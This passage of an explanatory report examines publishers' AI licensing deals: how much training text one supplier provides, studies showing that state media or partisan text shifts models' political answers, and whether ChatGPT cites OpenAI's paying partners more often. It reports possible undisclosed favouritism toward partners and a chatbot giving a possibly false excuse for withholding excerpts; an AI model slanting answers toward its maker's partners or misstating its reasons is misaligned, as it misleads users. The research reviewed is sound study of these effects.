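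In the example, s is 100,000 and n is 900,000, so the publisher has 10 per cent of the text on the subject. If the model sees its articles four times, the share rises to 31 per cent. A local newspaper could have that large a share of the text about its council, or a trade journal of the text about its regulator, while supplying a tiny fraction of the whole corpus. Its influence may not match its share, however. If the other 900,000 documents all describe the council in the same way, the newspaper's different view may have little effect on the model.

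State media supply a sizeable share of the web text in some languages. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a widely used set of cleaned pages from Common Crawl, for outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence. They found 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. These outlets supplied only 0.2 to 0.6 per cent of the English pages in each crawl, 0.2 per cent of the Chinese pages and 1.0 per cent of the Russian pages. But they supplied 7.8 per cent of the pages in Belarusian, 8.3 per cent in Turkmen and 17.8 per cent in Uyghur.

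State media can supply a large share of a language's pages without those pages being propaganda. They supply 6.8 per cent of the pages in Māori and 6.4 per cent in Scottish Gaelic, all from public broadcasters with editorial independence. In Uyghur, outlets under editorial control account for 58.5 per cent of the state media pages, or about a tenth of all pages in the language. The census applies that label to Radio Free Asia, which the American government funds, as well as to Chinese outlets.

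The census counts text but does not measure its effect on a model. An experiment on Chinese state media, published in Nature, did test that effect. The census also counts some articles more than once, because FineWeb removes duplicates only within each crawl. Without repeats across crawls, the total would be 58 million. A model that answers in Uyghur can also draw on what it learned in other languages, so 17.8 per cent of the pages may affect its answers less than that share suggests.

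Still, the census supports the point about small subjects. A deal with the main newspaper or broadcaster in a small language could give one supplier a larger share of the training text in that language than any English-language publisher could have of the English text.

### What does a deal add to the text already scraped?

A deal adds less than these shares suggest if the developer already had the text, and much licensed news was probably in web crawls before the deals were signed. *Infini-News* (2026) offers 1.3 billion searchable articles from Common Crawl's separate news archive, 65 times as many as the publisher in the example has. A licence can still add paywalled articles and articles from before August 2016, which the archive lacks, and articles from outlets that began to block Common Crawl's crawler in late 2023, which it may under-represent.

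Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that 34.2 per cent of 3,668 news outlets blocked OpenAI's training crawler. Among outlets that the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check rates as highly factual, the share was 55 per cent. Several publishers, including the Wall Street Journal, The Times and Bild, allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked others. A deal may determine which company can still collect new articles from these papers.

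Careful reporting makes up a small share of open training data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that highly factual outlets supplied 0.46 per cent of FineWeb's tokens in the 2020 release and 0.26 per cent in the 2025 one. Both work at French research institutes rather than for publishers' trade associations, which have an interest in high estimates of what AI companies have taken from publishers. At the 2025 rate, these outlets would together supply about 39 billion of 15 trillion tokens. If crawlers had never reached the example's archive, its 14 billion tokens would increase that supply by more than a third. A deal could therefore noticeably change the reporting in a corpus while barely affecting the corpus as a whole.

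A licensed article that duplicates a scraped one does not necessarily count twice in training. Ettinger and colleagues removed exact and near copies from their web collection, cutting it from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. If hundreds of papers had reprinted a news agency's story, this process would remove most of the extra copies too. A licence for text the developer already holds may therefore provide only a cleaner copy and legal safety, which does not change the model's weights.

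The Norwegian study gives a hint of how much overlap with earlier training data can matter. Copyrighted text clearly helped models trained from scratch, but made very little difference to models that started from Mistral 7B, which the French company Mistral had already trained. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* gives two possible explanations. Mistral's undisclosed training data may already have contained similar text, or extra text of any kind may help less once a model has been trained on a great deal. Either would reduce what a deal adds for a large commercial developer, but only the first depends on the developer having already scraped the material.

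GPT-NL, at the opposite extreme, avoids open web crawls and Wikipedia on principle, according to Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright*, although van Oort and colleagues included some web pages with permissive licences. Without the publishers' agreement, its training data would have contained almost none of their articles.

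## Does training on a supplier's text change a model's political opinions?

Training a model on one kind of text can change its political answers, and a few thousand documents can be enough. Researchers have shown this with state media, partisan news, forum posts and encyclopaedias. None of them tested an archive that an AI company had licensed from a publisher, so conclusions about licensing deals depend on how closely such an archive resembles the text they tested.

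### Chinese state media in the training data

The Chinese government scripts some news articles, which newspapers, apps and websites then carry in much the same words. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, May 2026) presents six studies of whether such text reaches language models and changes their answers.

The researchers first searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text in many languages that includes 189.5 million Chinese documents. They split each document into runs of five words and measured the overlap with two sets of official text: scripted news articles, and articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a Communist Party study app. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, overlapped enough to count as a match, roughly 41 times the share that comes from Chinese Wikipedia. The rate was far higher among documents that mention political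 leaders or institutions, and it peaked at 24 per cent for texts about the party's plenums, according to the companion page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* The threshold for a match was fairly low (a similarity of 0.2, where 1 means identical), so some of these documents may only quote official articles at length.

Most of the matching text was no longer on official sites. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* reports that only about 12 per cent of the matches came from known government or news domains. This may explain why Li and colleagues, who counted pages by outlet, found that state media supplied only 0.2 per cent of the Chinese pages in FineWeb. Twelve per cent of 1.64 per cent is also about 0.2 per cent, though the agreement may be partly coincidence because the two teams searched different collections. A developer who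 blocked only the official websites would probably miss most of the official text.

The second study looked for traces of the same text in commercial models, whose training data is secret. The researchers gave each model the first half of a distinctive phrase from state media and checked whether it produced the rest. The models completed 3 to 10 per cent of these phrases, at least as high a rate as for phrases from the general web. A model would almost never complete such a phrase if it weren't in the training data, so the models were very likely trained on official text or copies of it. The study does not measure opinions, because a model can complete a slogan without favouring the government in its own answers.

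### The experiment

In the third study, the researchers changed the training text themselves. They continued pretraining Llama-2-13b, an open model that Meta released in 2023, on one of three Chinese collections: scripted news, other articles from state-controlled media, or general web text from CulturaX. They then asked the retrained model about China's leaders, institutions and politics, and compared its answers with those of a Llama 2 model without the extra pretraining. After only 6,400 scripted news documents, the retrained model gave the more pro-government answer in nearly 80 per cent of comparisons, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if the extra text had made no difference.

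*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' own article in Good Authority, gives an example of how retraining changed a model's answer. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, with power concentrated in the central government. The retrained model answered that "China is a democratic country" with a socialist form of democracy.

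The figure of 80 per cent overstates the effect of the scripted articles alone. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* shows that all three collections made the answers more favourable, even the general web text, so part of the change came from extra training on Chinese text of any kind. Ordinary state media had a larger effect than general text, and scripted news had the largest. The difference between scripted news and general text is a fairer measure of what the scripting added. The percentage also measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much.

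The experiment also doesn't show that 6,400 articles would change a commercial model's political opinions. The researchers urge caution because recently seen documents influence a model more, and this model saw the articles after all its original pretraining. In an ordinary pretraining run, the same articles would be scattered among billions of others. Meta had also trained Llama 2 mostly on English, so the model had seen little other Chinese text that might have offset the new material.

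The effect also spread to languages the added text was not written in. It was largest in those with similar writing systems, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with the training text. A supplier that publishes in one language could therefore affect answers in another, though probably less strongly.

### Do commercial chatbots show the same pattern?

In *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, Waight and colleagues compared each model's answers in two languages because they could not retrain the models behind commercial chatbots. If Chinese state media had influenced a model, its answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Nine annotators compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, without knowing which language each had come from. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3 per cent of pairs.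 For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8 per cent, close to chance. This rules out the explanation that the model is more flattering about every country in Chinese.

The researchers wrote those questions themselves, so the fifth study used 822 political questions that people had asked ChatGPT in Chinese. Claude 3 Sonnet's Chinese answers were more favourable nearly 75 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o's about 68 per cent. GPT-4o judged its own answers and another Anthropic model judged Claude's, so this audit is less independent than the one with human annotators.

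The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its language. The researchers asked about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in that language, then compared the results with the country's World Press Freedom Index rating. In the lowest-rated countries, Claude 3 Sonnet's local-language answers were more favourable than its English ones 75 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent in the highest-rated countries.

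The pattern has continued in newer models. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, reran the audits on models available in spring 2026 and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers across 38 countries. The newer models also completed far more of the state media phrases. *Cross-National Audit*, which explains the method, notes that the rerun left out questions a model refused to answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, refused about a third of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5 per cent, so their scores are based on rather different sets of questions.

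Of the six studies, only the Llama 2 experiment shows cause and effect, because the researchers changed the training text and saw the answers change. The first two show that official text is in a public training collection and that commercial models have probably learned from it. The two audits and the country comparison found only correlations, so other explanations are possible. Chinese-language text might favour the government even without scripted news, for example because people censor themselves online. Developers may also do less post-training in smaller languages, or a model may adapt its answer to the kind of user it infers from the language. Messing found DeepSeek V4 Pro strongly favourable to China in both Chinese and English, which a difference between Chinese and English text cannot explain, so other factors matter too.

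Together, the studies are good evidence that state media has influenced commercial models, but they do not show how much of the gap between languages is due to that influence.

### Do models share the politics of their training data?

Another approach is to measure the politics of a whole training set and see whether the model's opinions match. This is possible only for models whose developers publish their data. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) did this for three families of open models (Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia), chosen because their training data hardly overlap.

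The researchers drew between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each dataset and had two language models label them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most documents had nothing to do with politics. On average, 5.4 per cent of the pretraining documents and about 2.5 per cent of the post-training documents leaned left or right. The table gives the results from the latest version of Ceron and colleagues' work. The last column shows how closely a model's positions matched those in the data.

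| Training data | Model and stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio | Correlation with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, mid-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 (not significant) |
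| Example answers | Olmo 3, fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Preference data | Olmo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

The true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents may be somewhat higher. When the researchers tested their labelling method on news articles that people had already rated, it correctly identified 75 per cent of the right-leaning ones but only 59 per cent of the left-leaning ones, and labelled many of the rest neutral. On the other hand, the method's instructions defined left and right by American party politics and listed "estate tax", the legal name of an American tax, as a left-leaning term, so it may have labelled some documents left-leaning because they used official vocabulary.

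To compare data with models, the researchers needed a common scale. They chose eight policy issues, such as social welfare, migration and environmental protection, and had another language model label each document as supporting or opposing each policy. For every issue they then calculated

stance of the data = (supporting − opposing) ÷ (supporting + opposing).

If 80 documents support a larger welfare state and 20 oppose it, the stance score is 0.6. A score of 1 means every document with a view supports the policy, and −1 means every one opposes it.

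The models scored similarly on 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. To allow for the effect of wording, the researchers used six versions of each statement, including a negated one, with 12 instructions. They collected 30 answers to each combination, or 2,160 per statement. A model that always agreed with statements favouring a policy would score close to 1 on it, and one that answered inconsistently would score close to 0.

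Across the eight issues, the model's stances correlated with those in its training data at an average of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. This is very high for political opinions, but it is weak evidence that the data caused the model's stances.

Each correlation uses only eight points, one per issue, so its margin of error is wide. For Falcon 2, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98. The average combines seven model-dataset pairs, but five involve versions of Olmo 3, so they are far from seven independent tests.

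The eight issues are not independent of one another either. Both the data and the models tend to support a larger welfare state, environmental protection, a liberal society and an open foreign policy, and to oppose free-market economics and strict limits on migration and public spending. Any left-leaning source will produce roughly this pattern of high and low scores, so two unconnected ones, such as a Swedish party manifesto and an American student newspaper, would probably correlate strongly too.

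The datasets themselves provide the best counter-evidence. Although the pretraining collections hardly overlap, their stances correlate with each other at an average of 0.96. A model's opinions would therefore match the data of a rival almost as well as its own. Suppose a model correlates at 0.88 with its own training data, which correlates at 0.96 with a second collection. The rules of correlation then require the model's match with the second collection to be at least

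0.88 × 0.96 − √((1 − 0.88²) × (1 − 0.96²)) ≈ 0.71,

and it could be as high as 0.98, even if the developer never used that collection. Ceron and colleagues accept that their results are "associative rather than causal".

The developers filtered and combined web text in quite different ways, yet their training sets contain much the same political stances, apart from some differences in strength on foreign and economic policy. If such large differences in method barely change a training set's overall leaning, licensing one more newspaper is unlikely to do so. However, the comparison covers only broad issues, and a supplier could still change what the data contains about a particular politician or institution.

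*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) has more data points but the same problem. The study used 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, gun control and voting rights. The researchers searched training collections for documents about each case and had a language model score how far each document supported the court's decision. They then asked eight chat models for their views on each case 30 times. The answers from two versions of an earlier Olmo model correlated with their pretraining data, Dolma, at 0.57 and 0.63, but matched surveys of the American public much less closely.

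A correlation of 0.63 means the data could account for about 40 per cent of the variation in the model's answers. But most of the other models also correlated with Dolma, including GPT-4o, whose training data is secret. Xu and colleagues suggest that the large web collections have similar political leanings. Their result is consistent with models picking up opinions from web text in general, but it cannot show which collection an opinion came from, let alone which supplier.

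### What can post-training change?

Post-training may strengthen, weaken or replace whatever a model learns from a supplier's articles. Olmo 3's positions pointed in the same direction before and after post-training, but most became more pronounced. Few of the example answers used for fine-tuning were political, but among those that were, left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than six to one. Stances in the fine-tuning examples were significantly stronger than those in the pretraining data on five of the eight issues.

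In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) found a similar difference across a range of models. He compared their wording with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, and examined their policy recommendations and how warmly they wrote about public figures. By all three measures, models that had only been through pretraining leaned mildly left, and the finished chatbots leaned further left. Rozado points out that the pretrained-only models often write incoherently, which could hide a stronger leaning. The contrast therefore suggests, but does not prove, that post-training added the difference.

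Xu and colleagues found no significant link between Olmo's views on the court cases and its post-training data. That is weak evidence that no link exists, because in the example answers they found relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases, and in the preference data for only 10. *Value Drifts* found that models get most of their values from the example answers, so a developer could well override the effect of a publisher's text when training on those answers.

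### Partisan news, forums and encyclopaedias

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) reported the first well-known experiment on partisan text, which is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers continued the pretraining of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of similar size. Three were collections of news, one each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and three were collections of Reddit posts sorted the same way. The researchers then gave the models the Political Compass test, which uses 62 statements to place people on an economic and a social scale, each running from −10 to 10.

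Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left and right-leaning text moved them to the right. The biggest change came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, but most changes were much smaller. On average, news moved RoBERTa's social score by 0.64 points and its economic score by 0.61, while Reddit posts moved them by 1.60 and 0.90. Training for longer and on more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes.

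These results suggest that a forum could have more political influence on a model than a newspaper with the same amount of text. Feng and colleagues think the difference on social questions arises because people on social media argue more about those questions, while news covers more economics. It may also matter that forum users state their opinions more bluntly than reporters do, though the experiment did not test this.

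The age of the text mattered as well. When the researchers split each collection at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, models trained on the later text usually ended up further from the political centre. A publisher's archive from the 1990s might therefore have a different effect from its recent articles, even if its editorial line has never changed.

The added text also affected tasks that did not ask for an opinion. Feng and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa to spot false claims. Versions that had already been trained on left-leaning text were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with left-leaning ones such as CNN, while those trained on right-leaning text did the reverse. A questionnaire alone could miss this influence.

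Later work gives less reason to think models resist being pushed to the extremes. Rozado's comparison included two experimental models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, whose makers had deliberately fine-tuned them on politically skewed data. Both ended up closer to the extremes than any other model he tested. Waight and colleagues used ordinary pretraining text, as Feng and colleagues had, but with a much larger model. They also found a clear shift. Their measure counts how often one answer was more favourable than another, so it cannot show whether the shift was larger than RoBERTa's.

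The closest thing to a test of named sources is a comparison of two encyclopaedias by Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*. They first simulated nearly 150,000 conversations and found that models accepted arguments from left-leaning users more often than from right-leaning ones. This happened even when both defended the same position, for instance when one opposed a tax because it would burden workers and the other because it would enlarge the state.

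The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the models on 52,304 matched articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the encyclopaedia that xAI produces with its Grok model. Depending on the training text, the preference for left-leaning users could largely disappear or even reverse. Both sets of articles covered the same subjects, so a difference in topics cannot easily explain the result. What the articles included and how they described it must have mattered, and perhaps their length or style did too.

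This is stronger evidence about sources than a comparison of left-wing and right-wing text in general. It suggests that a developer who swapped one reference work for another could change how a model treats its users. But Elbouanani and colleagues fine-tuned on the articles alone, and in a full pretraining run either encyclopaedia would be a small part of the training data.

### How far do these results apply to a newspaper archive?

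A large newspaper's archive contains far more than 6,400 articles, so the amount of text is not the main obstacle. A company that saves the articles for a late stage of training, as Apple did, comes closer to the conditions of the Llama 2 experiment than one that mixes them into the web crawl. Even then, the company would normally train on other material alongside them and then put the model through post-training.

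A more important difference is that scripted state media pushes in one direction, repeatedly praising the government and leaving out its critics. A commercial newspaper may have a strong editorial line, but its reporters quote politicians from several parties, its columnists disagree with each other, and much of its output is about sport, business or the weather. Many of these influences will cancel out within a single archive, and more may cancel out across a company's partners, as when OpenAI licenses both the Guardian and the New York Post.

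The Llama 2 experiment supports this, since scripted articles had a greater effect than other articles from state-controlled media. If looser coordination weakens the effect within state media, the effect should be weaker still in a newspaper whose writers are free to disagree. The small changes that Feng and colleagues got from partisan news also support this, although their models were tiny by today's standards.

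Official text also reaches a model from many places. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), Brandon Stewart, who co-wrote the Nature article, describes the same phrasing moving through newspapers, apps and reposts until it looks like part of the wider information environment. Most newspaper articles appear on one site and in scattered quotations, but many outlets reprint news agency stories. If those reprints get past a developer's filters, an agency's wording could spread through a training set much as scripted news does, whether or not the developer has a licence.

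When a government censors newspapers, the training data loses criticism of the government as well as gaining praise for it. The comparison of 37 countries measures both effects together. A licensing deal adds a publisher's archive to the training data without removing its rivals' articles. The results from countries with little press freedom are therefore a poor guide to how large an effect a deal could have.

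State media also reached CulturaX through ordinary web crawls, without any deal, so the Nature studies say little about the effect of buying text.

One general newspaper's archive probably has little effect on how far left or right a large model leans. An effect is more plausible on the narrow subjects and in the small languages where one supplier can provide much of the text, especially if the newspaper repeats a single view, for instance about its owner's business interests. A commercial archive most resembles state media under these conditions, but this is an inference from the experiments, and none of them showed it directly.

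None of these studies compared the political answers of models trained with and without a named publisher's licensed archive. An easy first step would be to test the Norwegian models trained with and without newspapers on statements like those Ceron and colleagues used. This would show how Norwegian newspapers as a group affect a model's opinions, but not how any single newspaper does.

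## Do chatbots favour the outlets their makers pay?

ChatGPT seems to cite OpenAI's partners more often than would be expected from how often other chatbots cite them. Nobody has shown that the deals cause this, and Google's and Perplexity's partners get little or no similar advantage.

A company could favour its partners, deliberately or by accident, either when the search system picks pages for the model to read or when the model picks which of those pages to use and credit.

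### What OpenAI promised

In 2024 OpenAI was offering publishers deals through its Preferred Publisher Program, and someone leaked the pitch deck to Adweek, an advertising trade magazine. Members would receive "priority placement" and "richer brand expression" in conversations, according to a forum repost of Adweek's article, *OpenAI looking to incorporate adtech into ChatGPT*. The Decoder's *OpenAI thinks it knows what media is "high quality"*, which also draws on Adweek, describes formats such as quotations within the answer and links that appear when the user hovers over a word. Payments would depend partly on how many people viewed a publisher's content. In return, OpenAI would get the publisher's current articles and archives, including for training.

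OpenAI confirmed that it was talking to publishers but said Adweek's report contained "a number of mischaracterizations and outdated information". The deck is therefore evidence of what OpenAI once offered, but not necessarily of what any contract contains.

"Priority placement" is also ambiguous. ChatGPT might select a partner's articles more often, or it might select articles the same way as before but display the partner's more prominently. A bigger link could bring the publisher more readers, but it would not change which reporting the answer relies on.

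When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search feature that autumn, Adam Fry of OpenAI told The Verge that partners "won't be automatically given higher priority in queries", as quoted by Poynter (2024), an American journalism institute. Two current OpenAI help pages are vaguer and don't mention licensing deals. *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says the ranking uses "multiple factors" intended to find relevant, reliable information, and that no website is guaranteed placement. *Publishers and Developers* says any public website can appear, but a site must admit OpenAI's search crawler if it wants ChatGPT to summarise its pages.

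A ranking system could still favour partners without using a list of them. Varun Shetty, who runs OpenAI's media partnerships, said in June 2026 that the company had wanted relationships with "at least a few trusted quality publishers" in its priority markets before launching search there, as Tobitt (2026) reports in *OpenAI not planning to share advertising revenue with publishers*. If the system ranks outlets by the same standard of quality, it will tend to favour the ones OpenAI chose as partners. Shetty also said OpenAI was considering a news experience "slightly more differentiated" from the rest of its search, so the way ChatGPT displays partners may change again.

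### How often do partners appear?

Poynter's Alex Mahadevan ran an informal test on 1 November 2024, just after the launch. Of the first 100 links ChatGPT gave him, only 32 led to sites without an OpenAI deal. When he asked for news about cities in Florida, he got the New York Post, the Sun and People, all owned by OpenAI partners, but not the state's largest newspapers. In a search involving the South Florida Sun Sentinel, which was suing OpenAI, ChatGPT said it could not provide excerpts because of the legal proceedings. Chatbots often give false explanations for their behaviour, so this may not have been the real reason. One person's searches on one day are also weak evidence of how ChatGPT behaves two years later.

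The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, ran a more systematic test for *Revealed* (2026). Its researchers used the chatbot Claude to generate 100 news queries at random, then put them to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above Google's search results. They analysed more than 2,500 links from October and November 2025, counting only those inside the text of an answer (Tobitt, *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*, 2026).

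ChatGPT cited the Guardian, an OpenAI partner, in 58 per cent of its answers. It never cited the BBC, which blocks OpenAI's crawlers and is the most popular news outlet in Britain. IPPR points to licensing as one reason chatbots use different sources, and says licensing risks shutting out smaller publishers.

IPPR's other results make the deal a less convincing explanation. Gemini cited the Guardian in 53 per cent of its answers, and the paper's share of all links to publishers was higher on Gemini (37 per cent) than on ChatGPT (27 per cent). A contract with OpenAI cannot explain the Guardian's success on a Google product. The Sun, which is covered by News Corp's deal with OpenAI, appeared in only 1 per cent of ChatGPT's answers. Reuters and the Independent came second and third on ChatGPT, though neither is on Tobitt's list of OpenAI's main partners.

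German evidence gives more reason to suspect favouritism. The think tank Agora asked five AI systems for current news on subjects such as migration and the economy, and collected 4,811 citations from 675 prompts, according to a summary by the communications agency Fink & Fuchs. Four of the systems cited public broadcasters most often (Tagesschau for AI Overviews and Perplexity, ZDFheute for Claude, and Deutschlandfunk for Gemini). ChatGPT cited Welt, an Axel Springer newspaper, more often than the other nine outlets in its top ten combined. Agora's researchers name OpenAI's deal with Axel Springer as one possible factor. Welt's reputation probably doesn't fully explain the result, because the other four systems preferred other outlets when asked about the same news.

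Another German study, *ChatGPT as a news recommender system* by Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues, compared answers from the ChatGPT website with answers from the API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. It found more outlets with licensing agreements in the website's answers. According to The Decoder, the researchers collected more than 24,000 answers over five weeks. Axel Springer's Welt and Bild together supplied about 13 per cent of the references on the website and 2 per cent through the API. Welt was the top source on the website and 61st through the API, while Bild ranked fifth and 158th.

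OpenAI may use some partners' content only in its own product, perhaps because a contract permits display in ChatGPT but not in other companies' software. This is conjecture, and the website also favours well-known German outlets unconnected to Axel Springer. Public broadcasters supplied 34.6 per cent of sources on the website and 12.2 per cent through the API, a nearly threefold difference, while the share of Welt and Bild was more than six times as high on the website. A general preference for familiar outlets could explain part of Axel Springer's lead, but probably not all of it.

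The two versions of ChatGPT also differ on subjects other than news. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) compared their answers to shopping questions and found that 60.9 per cent of the pairs had no linked website in common. The API gave more links to manufacturers, while ChatGPT's website gave more to technology publications such as TechRadar, Tom's Hardware and Tom's Guide. Future, an OpenAI partner, owns all three, so ChatGPT's website may favour partners, or it may favour product reviews, which Future publishes in large numbers.

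Welt and Bild are both conservative and feature prominently among ChatGPT's German sources, but The Decoder reports that the average political leaning of the outlets ChatGPT cited was close to that of the German population. A partner can therefore become much more visible without shifting the overall political balance of the sources, though someone who reads a single answer based on Welt still gets Welt's choice of facts.

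### The largest comparison

OtterlyAI's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) covers far more citations than any of these tests. It matched 129.3 million citations made by seven AI search platforms in June 2026 with 91 licensing deals covering 314 publishers' websites. OtterlyAI sells tools for monitoring how often chatbots cite a brand, and its partner in the study, PressRanger, sells software for pitching stories to journalists. Both companies benefit if marketers believe that coverage in the right outlet will get their brands into chatbots' answers.

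On ChatGPT, news pages from OpenAI's partners received an average of 10.2 citations each, 48 per cent more than the 6.9 for pages from publishers with no deal. The averages include only pages that were cited at least once, so they don't measure how likely ChatGPT was to cite a given article at all.

Lists of the best products, buying guides, money advice and reviews made up 58.8 per cent of all citations to licensed publishers, while dated news articles made up 5.1 per cent. The study is therefore more informative about the publishers ChatGPT cites for advice on insurance or headphones than about those it cites for election news.

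The difference of 48 per cent is weak evidence of favouritism by itself, because OpenAI may have signed publishers that every chatbot cites often. BuzzStream, which also sells software to marketers, makes this argument in *Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?*, a study of about 4 million citations from ChatGPT and three Google products. OpenAI's partners received 28.5 per cent of ChatGPT's news citations, but they also owned seven of the ten most-cited news sites in the combined data for all four products. By BuzzStream's count in March 2026, OpenAI had signed 17 publishers and Google had signed one.

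AP was the only Google partner in that count, and Gemini never cited it in BuzzStream's data. This is good evidence that a deal does not guarantee citations, though Gemini may use AP's live feed without linking to it. BuzzStream suggests that deals have little effect on citations because they mainly cover training, while citations come from live search. That explanation doesn't fit the many contracts that explicitly license summaries, quotations and links.

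OtterlyAI has a partial answer to the argument about popularity. It took publishers that had signed with OpenAI and no other AI company, and compared their results at home, on ChatGPT, with their results away, on the other platforms. Their pages received 112 per cent more citations than those of unlicensed publishers on ChatGPT, and 45 per cent more elsewhere. If popularity raises a publisher's citations by the same proportion on every platform, dividing one result by the other removes it:

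home advantage = (1 + 1.12) ÷ (1 + 0.45) ≈ 1.46.

These publishers' pages therefore did about 46 per cent better on ChatGPT than expected from their results elsewhere. Publishers signed only with Perplexity did 6 percentage points better on Perplexity than elsewhere, and those signed only with Google did no better on Google's products. Publishers signed by OpenAI, Amazon, Meta or Perplexity had advantages of 61 to 85 per cent on Microsoft's Copilot. OtterlyAI reasonably attributes this to the publishers' size, since a deal with a rival gives Microsoft no reason to favour them.

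The study's main claim is that OpenAI "visibly rewards" its partners, but its methods section describes the findings as association, not causation. The data cover a single month. Five media groups received 69 per cent of the citations to licensed publishers, so a few popular websites could account for much of the difference.

### What else could explain the home advantage?

Differences in access are the most obvious alternative explanation, because a publisher can allow one company's crawler and block another's. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 per cent of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2 per cent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. The study suggests that xAI, Grok's maker, may be less strict about respecting the BBC's wishes. A publisher that signs only with OpenAI may well block other companies' crawlers. Their chatbots would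 then cite it less often, and ChatGPT would appear to favour it.

Access is a rival explanation for the extra citations only if the publisher would have admitted OpenAI's crawler without a contract. If it admitted the crawler because of the contract, the deal changed what ChatGPT's users read, though without any boost in the ranking. Either way, a publisher without a contract could give the crawler the same access by lifting its block.

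Blocking crawlers does not always keep a publisher's work out of chatbot answers. Perplexity cited the BBC more than any other news outlet in IPPR's test, even though the BBC blocks its crawlers. Perplexity says that it respects such blocks but also relies on outside crawling companies, which it has now told to respect them too. At the time, publishers could not keep their articles out of Google's AI Overviews without losing visibility in ordinary Google search. This may explain why the BBC appeared in 52.5 per cent of those summaries but never on Gemini.

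The chatbots' search systems also differ in ways unrelated to deals. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed more than 366,000 citations in answers to questions from real users. He scored how similar two models' news sources were, with 1 meaning the same mix. Pairs of models from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99, and pairs from different companies between 0.11 and 0.58. OpenAI's models cited Reuters most, Google's cited the Indian site indiatimes.com and Perplexity's cited the BBC. Perplexity had no deal with the BBC, which threatened to sue it in June 2025. Since a search system can favour an outlet without a deal, ChatGPT could also favour some partners for reasons unrelated to their deals.

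If OpenAI favours its partners, *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) suggests that the cause probably lies in ChatGPT's search step. Chen and Koudas collected 158,099 answers to commercial questions over 90 days, then sent the questions through the chatbots' APIs again to see which pages each search retrieved. Every page that ChatGPT cited had come from its own search. Among pages from the same website, the search results explained 32 per cent of the variation in ChatGPT's citations, while page properties such as length and layout explained 2.8 per cent.

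Chen and Koudas also show that comparisons between websites can easily mislead. Pages with a block of frequently asked questions received 18.1 per cent more citations than pages without one, but within a single website such pages had no significant advantage. Popular websites use these blocks more often, so the difference reflected the sites' popularity rather than the format. A licence is harder to test this way because it usually covers a publisher's whole website, leaving no unlicensed pages for comparison. A researcher would have to compare the same publisher before and after it signed.

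The kind of page matters too. If ChatGPT relies on product reviews more than other chatbots do, publishers with many reviews will have an advantage there even without a licensing deal. OtterlyAI's division removes only the advantages a publisher has equally on all platforms. It doesn't remove the effects of any tendency ChatGPT has to favour certain formats or subjects, or of differences in access and search.

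It also doesn't account for how OpenAI chose its partners. Shetty says OpenAI looked for publishers that would make search appealing in countries where many people used ChatGPT. Such publishers would probably have done well on ChatGPT without a contract, and perhaps better there than on products designed for other users.

One technical study found no sign that ChatGPT gives partners' pages special treatment. The French search consultancy RESONEO examined the data behind more than 1,200 ChatGPT answers for *What ChatGPT pulls, what it shows, what it cites* (2026). Some results came from OpenAI's own index, and others from copies of Google's search results. Within OpenAI's index, extracts from hundreds of outlets without a deal had the same format, length and freshness as those from partners. This is evidence against ChatGPT receiving longer or newer extracts from partners, but OpenAI could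 still place partners higher in the results or include more of their pages.

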